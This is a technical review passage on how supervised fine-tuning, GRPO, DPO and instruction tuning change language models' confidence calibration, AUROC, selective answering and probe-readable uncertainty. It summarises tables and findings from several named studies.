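SFT substantially improved both discrimination and calibration. DPO lowered the average AUROC, while GRPO left it almost unchanged, and both methods reduced the average ECE. Of these averages, only DPO's AUROC supports the claim in the paper's abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

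| Task | Score | Starting model | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | label probability | .817 | .839 | .819 | .761 |
| CommonsenseQA | label probability | .803 | .847 | .786 | .803 |
| AG News | label probability | .750 | .842 | .700 | .751 |
| HellaSwag | label probability | .809 | .898 | .807 | .850 |
| GSM8K | self-evaluation | .773 | .897 | .799 | .629 |
| TriviaQA | self-evaluation | .829 | .908 | .869 | .851 |
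| TriviaQA with documents | self-evaluation | .863 | .924 | .886 | .850 |

GRPO raised AUROC by 0.023 to 0.040 on all three self-evaluation tasks but lowered it on three of the four label tasks, so its average barely changed. DPO's average AUROC fell almost entirely because of GSM8K. Without that task, it would be only 0.001 below the starting model's.

The DPO run was also an unusual test of DPO on open questions. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string, so these pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer to an empty one, but not to a wrong one. This may have contributed to the decline on GSM8K, although AUROC on TriviaQA rose with the same kind of pairs. DPO also used half the learning rate of the other methods, and it trained on half as many prompts as SFT because the two answers to each question took up two places in a batch. The experiment is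 therefore better evidence about SFT than about how the other two methods rank.

### What changed on TriviaQA

TriviaQA without documents is the most informative of the seven tasks because accuracy on it hardly changed, so accuracy cannot explain the change in ranking. For each task, Xie and colleagues divided the answers into ten equal groups by confidence and listed each group's accuracy. The selective risks in the table are calculated from those accuracies.

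| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2% | .829 | .255 | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| SFT | 52.5% | .908 | .050 | 14.2% | 5.3% |
| GRPO | 54.4% | .869 | .191 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| DPO | 53.3% | .851 | .172 | 16.9% | 11.6% |

The SFT model answered slightly fewer questions correctly overall than the starting model, but it made half as many mistakes at 30% coverage. DPO raised AUROC but made the system slightly less accurate at 30% coverage, because its most confident answers were correct no more often than answers ranked somewhat lower.

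In the starting model, confidence jumped from 0.23 in a group with 24% accuracy to 0.98 in one with 34%. After GRPO, it jumped from 0.01 in a group with 44% accuracy to 0.96 in one with 67%. GRPO thus moved the jump close to 50% accuracy, where the theory predicts it for a right-or-wrong reward, but did not make the increase gradual.

Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to better accuracy. That cannot be the reason on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose by only 0.2 points with GRPO and fell by 0.9 with DPO. A better explanation is that the score now jumps from near 0 to near 1 at a different level of accuracy. If a score can only take values near 0 or 1, its average gap from accuracy is smallest when it jumps at 50% accuracy.

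After SFT, confidence rose gradually from 0.12 in the lowest group to 0.94 in the highest, while accuracy rose from 5% to 98%. The model was therefore slightly underconfident in the highest group and slightly overconfident in the lowest, the reverse of the usual error.

### Targets written by the model itself

For GSM8K and TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used the first one that reached the correct result as the training target, instead of the answer in the dataset. With this procedure, which they call self-distillation, the model learned from text in its own style and only from answers it could already produce.

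The source of the solutions used for fine-tuning had a large effect on accuracy. The starting model solved 92.5% of the GSM8K test problems. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered this to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on self-distilled solutions raised it to 94.6%. The paper gives no AUROC or ECE for the model trained on the dataset's solutions, so it does not show whether the source also affects confidence.

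### The retrieval test

A confidence score can also determine when a system retrieves documents. In Xie and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, the model first answered from memory. If its confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, had the model answer again, and kept whichever answer had the higher confidence.

| Model | Threshold | Share of questions with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (points) |
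|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 |
| Starting model | 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.2 |
| Starting model | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 |
| Starting model | always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 |
| SFT | 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| SFT | 0.2 | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| SFT | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| SFT | 0.9 | 83.5% | 19.7 |
| SFT | always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model got 95% of the possible gain from 58% of the retrievals. Moving the starting model's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changed its share of retrievals by less than six percentage points, because few of its scores fell between those values.

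Much of this difference is in the level of the scores. The starting model's six most confident groups all had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimals, but their accuracy rose from 45% to 94%. Higher scores still went with higher accuracy, and a threshold extremely close to 1 might have made use of this, but the test did not include one.

The SFT model's better confidence ranking did help it gain more from retrieval. In the least confident fifth of questions, its answers from memory were right 7% of the time, compared with 19% for the starting model, so retrieval could correct more mistakes. At about 20% retrieval, the SFT model gained 0.43 points of accuracy for each percentage point of retrieval, and the starting model gained 0.37. But the SFT model's accuracy without retrieval was 1.7 points lower. It reached 60.8% accuracy with retrieval for 19.4% of questions, while the starting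 model reached 62.1% with 21.5%. The starting model was therefore at least as good when retrieval was limited to about a fifth of questions.

### How far this differs from ordinary fine-tuning

On the three open-answer tasks, the SFT data included self-evaluation examples, which trained the model to make the same judgement that the test measured, on questions from the same datasets. These examples, rather than SFT in general, may therefore explain part of the gain in the reliability of confidence scores. Xie and colleagues did not train a version on the answers alone, which would have shown how much.

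The four label tasks are closer to ordinary fine-tuning because their training target is the correct label. On all four, AUROC rose by 0.022 to 0.092 and accuracy by 5 to 12 points. Hu and colleagues also found gains when they trained and tested on the same dataset. Neither result shows whether the gains extend to unfamiliar questions, because Xie and colleagues also tested only on tasks from the training data.

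The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues describe their method as a way to restore calibration afterward. A short round of SFT may repair scores that reinforcement learning pushed to the extremes without improving those of a base model, which tend to be calibrated already. The copy trained with GRPO received further reinforcement learning, so its small changes are weak evidence of what a first round would do.

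Fine-tuning a base model on general instructions has had nearly the opposite effect. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that such training generally weakened calibration, and that more steps usually made it worse. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, an instruction set with many similar examples, and less with a more varied set or with LoRA. Both results are consistent with the maximum-likelihood argument, which does not cover unfamiliar questions or memorised targets. They concern calibration, so the 2023 study did not show how training affected the ranking of answers by confidence.

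### Confidence before and after reasoning

A second controlled comparison ranks the methods differently. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same collection of mathematics problems by SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and a larger teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token. The SFT targets were correct solutions written by the same teacher, and the data contained no self-evaluation examples.

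Their first score uses only the probabilities for the first token of the solution, before the model has reasoned. It is the average of −log p over the most probable candidates, which is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability and the others have very little. AUROC measures how well this score predicts whether the most common answer among several sampled solutions will be right. They also tested a score computed after reasoning, by comparing an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the 10% of solutions that had the highest average confidence.

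| Version | AUROC before reasoning, four test sets | AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 | Majority vote | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | .594 | .613 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | .526 | .580 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | .320 | .255 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | .644 | .734 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

When confidence was measured before the model reasoned, SFT slightly weakened an already poor ranking of problems by difficulty. GRPO reversed the ranking, so the model was more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve. Reversing the sign of the GRPO model's score raises its AUROC on MATH500 from .255 to .745, higher than that of any other version. The score therefore still contained information about difficulty, although Li, Du and colleagues interpret the result as a weaker ability to assess it. An operator would need labelled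 problems to discover that the score was reversed.

The probability of an opening token may also depend little on how hard the problem is. A model that always begins its solutions with the same phrase will give that phrase a high probability whatever the problem, and training changes how a model begins its solutions.

After reasoning, GRPO gave the most useful score of the four versions, while the same filter lowered the SFT model's accuracy by 5.4 points. However, this experiment compared solutions to the same problem, whereas selective answering requires comparing answers to different problems. Discarding 90% of the solutions also leaves fewer votes to average out mistakes, so a loss of accuracy does not prove that the score was useless. GRPO's gain is clearer evidence because it came despite the smaller vote.

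Neither study shows which method is best for confidence estimation. Xie and colleagues trained and tested self-evaluation, while Li, Du and colleagues tested raw token probabilities, which none of the training was meant to improve.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a simpler case, in which training raised accuracy but did not make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers raised the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from 16.4% to 61.7%. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51, while ECE improved from 0.79 to 0.38. A model with the same final accuracy that always reported 100% confidence would have the same ECE and the same Brier score (0.38) as the trained model. The improvement in calibration therefore appears to come entirely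 from the higher accuracy.

Training with rewards aimed at confidence can still lower AUROC. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning for stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score, but AUROC fell as training went on.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions cover far more models than the controlled experiments do, but they show only the combined effect of all the training stages after the base model.

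The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the report found that ECE got worse after instruction tuning but did not examine how the scores themselves had shifted. Later studies have repeated the comparison with open models and more kinds of score.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. They used two confidence scores, the probability the model assigned to its chosen option and the probability it then stated, when asked, that its choice was right. Each table cell gives the base model's value followed by the instruction-tuned model's, in percent.

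| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE of option probability | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
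| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

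Confidence rose in every case by both measures. Proskurina and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as limited, and most were, but five of the nine were statistically significant and Mistral gained almost 12 points on CommonsenseQA. Option probabilities became less well calibrated in all nine cases, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 4.9% to 13.2%.

Stated confidence, by contrast, became better calibrated in six of the nine cases. The base models had mostly stated too little confidence. Llama answered 82% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. The same upward shift worsened the calibration of option probabilities that had been well calibrated before tuning.

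Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. With the same plain prompt for both versions, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the template raised ECE to 0.220, so most of the increase in ECE came from training. The increase ranged from 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B.

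Stated confidence also became less calibrated in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which appears to conflict with the results of Proskurina and colleagues. However, Proskurina and colleagues asked the model only about the option it had chosen, which was usually right, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong. If a model states 90% confidence in every option and answers 82% of the questions correctly, its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.08 in the first design and 0.65 in the second. The second design is a harsher test of whether a model can recognise a wrong answer, but the first is closer to what a user of selective answering sees.

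### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed only who appeared to have given the answer. One prompt placed the answer in the assistant's turn, and the other placed it in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 0.16 for the self-evaluation score, 0.18 for a stated percentage and 0.27 for a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

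The effect also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without answer options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, also gave self-evaluation scores 0.08 higher for answers presented as its own. Some prompts changed from "your answer" to "the answer" when the answer's position changed, so position may not explain the whole effect.

To remedy this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present the model's answer as if a user had written it and then ask the model for its confidence. This requires no calls beyond the second one that self-evaluation already needs. It also lowers the average score, which is bound to improve an overconfident model's ECE. It helps selective answering only if scores for wrong answers fall further than scores for right ones. They measured ECE and the Brier score, not AUROC. Their plots show no clear separation between right and wrong answers with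 either prompt, but the plots pool results from six models.

### Other scores and other tasks

Agreement scores show a similar pattern in calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when answering directly, but that many instruction-tuned versions were overconfident under the same conditions. When the tuned models reasoned in writing, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder mathematics problems. More capable base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Among overconfident models, calibration error tended to be smaller where accuracy was higher, but mainly because a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points.

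Instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting users' requests by purpose, a different task from question answering. ECE rose with instruction tuning in five pairs and fell in three. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE roughly halved, although its option probabilities had become less calibrated on all three of Proskurina and colleagues' benchmarks. Instruction tuning can therefore improve or worsen the same model's calibration, depending on the task and how the confidence score is computed.

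*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models often have token-based confidence values close to 1. The same bunching made it hard to set a threshold in the retrieval test.

### The ranking after instruction tuning

There is much less evidence on how instruction tuning affects discrimination, but it looks more favourable. Tao and colleagues found higher AUROC in the post-trained versions of Qwen3 than in the base versions, and Wang and Holmes found that selective answering with Llama 3.1 70B was about as good or better after instruction tuning. Training beyond that stage may matter less for short questions, since the average results in *Calibration Is Not Enough* differed only slightly between instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason at length.

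Agreement scores are a possible exception, because they need samples that differ. In *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of a set of TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by shared word pairs. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, so its AUROC among them is 0.5. In a larger run, 40% of 790 questions were of this kind. Token entropy, which does not need repeated samples, had an AUROC of 0.603 on them, which is a weak signal.

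Liu tracked the Mistral-based Zephyr models through training to find which stage reduces the variety of their answers. The share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group rose from 0.0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO, while average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 and then to 0.776. Liu concludes that DPO causes the loss of variety. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated at the DPO stage, but they too used Zephyr models, so the two findings concern a single training recipe. Tulu 3, another model family, ended at 0.5% after both DPO and reinforcement learning. The result also depends on how the samples are grouped. In the larger run, the share rose from 40% to 79% when Liu compared their meaning numerically instead of their wording.

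A model with poorer scores at the output may still retain the underlying information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of base models that raises or lowers their stated confidence. Adding the same direction to the activations of the instruction-tuned versions also changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested.

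## Experiments on why the signal changes

Fine-tuning could weaken a confidence score by erasing the model's information about which answers are doubtful, or by changing only how that information reaches the output. If the information is still in the model, a probe, another score or a small repair may recover it. If it is gone, the model has to relearn it.

### Facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. They first sorted questions by how well Google's base model PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked each question with ten prompts containing different worked examples, and for each prompt took the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

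| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | right with every prompt | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | right with some prompts | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. At the best stopping point, after five to ten epochs, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown ones made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned all the training facts, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen, from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the training facts were Unknown.

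A simple regression describes the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U,$$

where K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. Learning an Unknown half therefore costs about 4.15 points, close to the observed 4.2. A similar equation fitted seven kinds of question that the training data did not contain, so the harm spread beyond the kinds of fact in training.

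Training on Unknown facts also made the model worse at answering questions about facts it had known well. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, it answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. After 50 epochs on the natural mix of categories, it still answered 95.5% correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy in these experiments, but not whether confidence also fell when a right answer turned wrong, which would reduce the harm to selective answering. In one variant, they replaced the targets of the Unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, it gave 36 right and 22 wrong answers, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong with the original targets. The model could therefore still separate many of the questions it would fail from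 the rest when its training gave it a way to express doubt.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, examined how a fine-tuned model responds to questions it cannot answer. A model that cannot work out the answers to its unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by making the same prediction for all of them. Under supervised fine-tuning, the best such prediction is the distribution of those questions' target answers. Kang and colleagues expected the model to predict this distribution for new unfamiliar questions too.

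In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU with two different training sets. In the first, the target letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, half were B and half were C. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples caused the difference.

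The first model's top probability of 0.25 matches its chance of guessing right, so its output still reflects its uncertainty. If the right answers are evenly spread over the four letters, the second model is also right a quarter of the time, but its top probability is 0.5, so it is overconfident. It may still rank answers well if its top probability is above 0.5 on familiar questions.

Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of fallback. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or abstention, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for abstention was 0 instead, it increasingly abstained. Under the second scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds 0.6.

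Kang and colleagues' argument holds only while the model cannot learn the unfamiliar examples individually. Gekhman and colleagues' model eventually did learn them, and at that stage the loss is lowest when the model gives one confident answer to each training question. Longer training may therefore make a model confident in guesses that its low confidence would previously have revealed. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned answers became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. This could raise the scores of wrong answers, even on questions that don't resemble the training data. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, resemblance to the training data was at best weakly related to token probability.

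### Forgetting through interference

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a general habit of giving unsupported answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the loss of accuracy on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but revised the explanation. Kaplan and colleagues trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

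One experiment on the cause taught the model facts about invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a general habit of guessing, both kinds should do similar damage. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the name-like places and by at most 4 with the codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts and four degrees of resemblance, the loss rose with resemblance, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

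Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to an output vector u for its answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by

$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{new}}-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are inside the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also moves Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about a code hardly affects Milan.

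According to this account, the model first forgets facts whose right answer scored only slightly higher than the next candidate. Just after the wrong answer overtakes the right one, their scores are nearly equal, so confidence in the new mistake should still be low. Further training could widen the gap and raise that confidence. Kaplan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so neither prediction has been checked against a confidence score.

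The experiment does not fully rule out a habit of guessing. Codes are so distinctive that a model might learn to guess only when it sees one. The test questions also covered facts that the model knew well, while Kang and colleagues studied questions that a model could not answer. Interference may explain why a model starts making mistakes on facts it knew, and fallback guesses may explain how it responds to questions whose answers it never knew.

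Two changes to training reduced the forgetting. Updating only the attention layers kept accuracy on the known test facts at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned only 1% of the Unknown facts. Self-distillation, which adds a penalty to keep the output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of the model, kept accuracy at 91%, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. Because the penalty acts directly on output probabilities, it might protect confidence scores too.

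### What learning new facts does to the scores

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured confidence before and after models learned new facts. Their main score is the normalised probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the model can answer a question correctly. Unlike self-evaluation, this score is computed before the model answers. After factual fine-tuning, accuracy rose in all seven models tested, but the AUROC of this score fell in six. It fell most for Qwen 2.5 3B, from .739 to .519. The other changes ranged from −.042 to +.004, though the AUROC of the two smallest models had started near chance and had little room to fall.

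In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others. They also measured scores that a deployed filter could use. The table also includes a variant trained on the model's own responses, with only the wrong answers corrected and the loss computed on the answer alone.

| Measure on new questions | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Corrected own responses |
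|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.2% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| AUROC, "Can you answer this?" | .688 | .519 | .603 |
| AUROC, probability of the answer | .730 | .541 | .571 |
| AUROC, agreement in meaning | not reported | .567 | not reported |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | not reported | .526 | not reported |

After ordinary fine-tuning, all these scores were close to chance. This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on TriviaQA made answer probability a better score for every model they tested. Hu and colleagues' models also became more accurate on new questions, whereas Fu and colleagues' model became less accurate on them while reaching 87.4% on its training questions. That gap between training and new questions looks like the late stage of Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, when the model has learned many facts it did not know before fine-tuning.

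Lower accuracy cannot fully explain the weaker scores. The variant with corrected responses kept its accuracy on new questions, yet the AUROC of answer probability still fell from .730 to .571. It had also learned the new facts, with 96.6% accuracy on the training questions. This suggests that learning unknown facts can make answer probability worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, even when accuracy on new questions doesn't fall, although the evidence comes from one model and one dataset.

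After the factual fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues also trained the seven models to judge whether they could answer a question. AUROC then rose above its original level in all seven, and the models kept most of their accuracy gain. This fits the view that the models still contained useful information. But the extra training used labels marking which questions the model could answer, so it may have taught the models which topics are hard instead of restoring a lost signal.

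Fu and colleagues plotted Qwen3 8B's accuracy at different levels of coverage. The curves were nearly flat both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so answering fewer questions barely changed accuracy. The "Can you answer this?" score was therefore not a useful filter for this model even before fine-tuning.

### Reading the model's activations

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning damages only the expression of doubt. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much worse at declining questions that have no answer. They then trained probes on the fine-tuned model to separate answerable questions from questions with a false premise. These probes had a high AUROC at every layer, as did probes trained on the model before fine-tuning and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. After only 60 training steps on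 examples of when to refuse, the model regained much of its earlier behaviour.

The repair resets a small set of neurons to their values before fine-tuning. It selects neurons that matter for appropriate refusals but not for the new task, in the layers where fine-tuning changed such neurons most. It then adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. In the table, F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

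| Benchmark | F1: fine-tuned | F1: repaired | Refusal gap: fine-tuned | Refusal gap: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 | 68.3 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
| NEC | 35.5 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 | 71.7 | 17.1 | 38.0 |
| KUQ | 68.5 | 82.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 | 69.4 | 51.1 | 59.8 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, from 30.65% to 30.30%. The refusal gap measures discrimination better than F1, because a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 66.7 when half the questions are unanswerable. On FalseQA, F1 rose while the gap shrank, so the repaired model refused more often but less selectively. The gap widened on the other four benchmarks, most on NEC, which asks about things that do not exist.

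The repair copies old weights back into the model, so the recovered ability may come from those weights rather than from anything that survived fine-tuning. The quick recovery in 60 steps is also weak evidence of survival, since the model may have learned to recognise odd questions. The transferred probes are better evidence, but they too separate kinds of question, not right answers from wrong ones. A false premise can be visible in the wording of a question, whereas a filter has to catch wrong answers to ordinary questions.

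Other probe studies find little loss. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B and its fine-tuned versions. On the SFT version, probes trained on the base model averaged 91.3% accuracy, and probes trained on the SFT version itself averaged 90.6%. Adding the base model's "truth direction" to the activations of the later versions changed their true-or-false verdicts about as much as adding their own. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), truth probes made fewer errors on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 than on the base version at all seven sizes. For OLMo-3, the same improvement was already present after SFT.

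By contrast, training did change the direction that controls refusals. The instruction-tuned model refused every harmless request when Du and colleagues added its own refusal direction to its activations, but only 8% when they added the base model's. This direction relates to refusing harmful requests, not to declining questions the model can't answer, but the result shows that training can change what makes a model decline while leaving its representation of truth nearly intact.

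Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons", which make the output probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order, could explain the change in confidence. The base and later versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the change. The mechanism remains unknown.

Where a probe reads the activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on judging who wrote a text. Probes that read activations at the words of the text transferred well between versions. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, even newly trained probes did worse in four of the six model families on at least one collection of texts after post-training. Information can therefore remain readable at the words of the text but become harder to read where the model forms its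 answer.

Hu and colleagues' probes come closest to the task of selective answering because they predicted whether the model's own answer was right. After fine-tuning, they performed worse on NQ-Open but better on TriviaQA. The NQ-Open result suggests that some of the signal was lost, at least in the activations the probes used.

### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form that a simple classifier can use, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone, because fine-tuning may have moved it or stored it in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

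In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to every question about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, so its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of .964. This was only .076 higher than the AUROC of the model's own margin between the two answers, so a score based on output probabilities would already have worked well.

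The study also tested what information the probe used. A probe still reached .817 with the premises removed, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in a different order, the probe without the premises fell to .592, while the probe with the premises reached .915. Without such controls, a probe can appear to detect a model's judgement when it is partly detecting clues in the text.

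For factual questions, the topic may be enough to predict a model's mistakes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore separates features of the question that any model can represent from information specific to the answering model. One way to test for such information is to train a second probe on another model's activations for the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's mistakes equally well, the original probe's accuracy does not show that the first model's activations contain special information about its own reliability.

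A probe may also learn whether the model knows the answer to a question instead of whether the answer it gave is right. *Inside-Out* (2025) addresses this by training the probe on questions the model can answer, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The distinction matters for any method that uses a probe as its training target, because the probe's errors become errors in the target.

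### Whether confidence drives abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal confidence signal influences its own decisions. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, with four answer options each. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options. Its confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. In the second phase, it received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

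They then modelled the probability of abstaining as

$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_C\,\text{confidence}+\beta_D\,\text{difficulty}),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Difficulty was GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs with the options in different positions. Including it guards against the possibility that hard questions cause both low confidence and abstention. Confidence remained by far the strongest predictor, and difficulty added little (p = 0.053). An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

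GPT-4o's decisions to abstain followed its confidence, but they were poor at filtering out wrong answers. The model answered only 43.4% of the questions in the second phase, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of calibration questions, its confidence had an AUROC of .90. If that also held for the main set, an external threshold on the first-phase confidence scores would give an accuracy of at least 81% at the same coverage.

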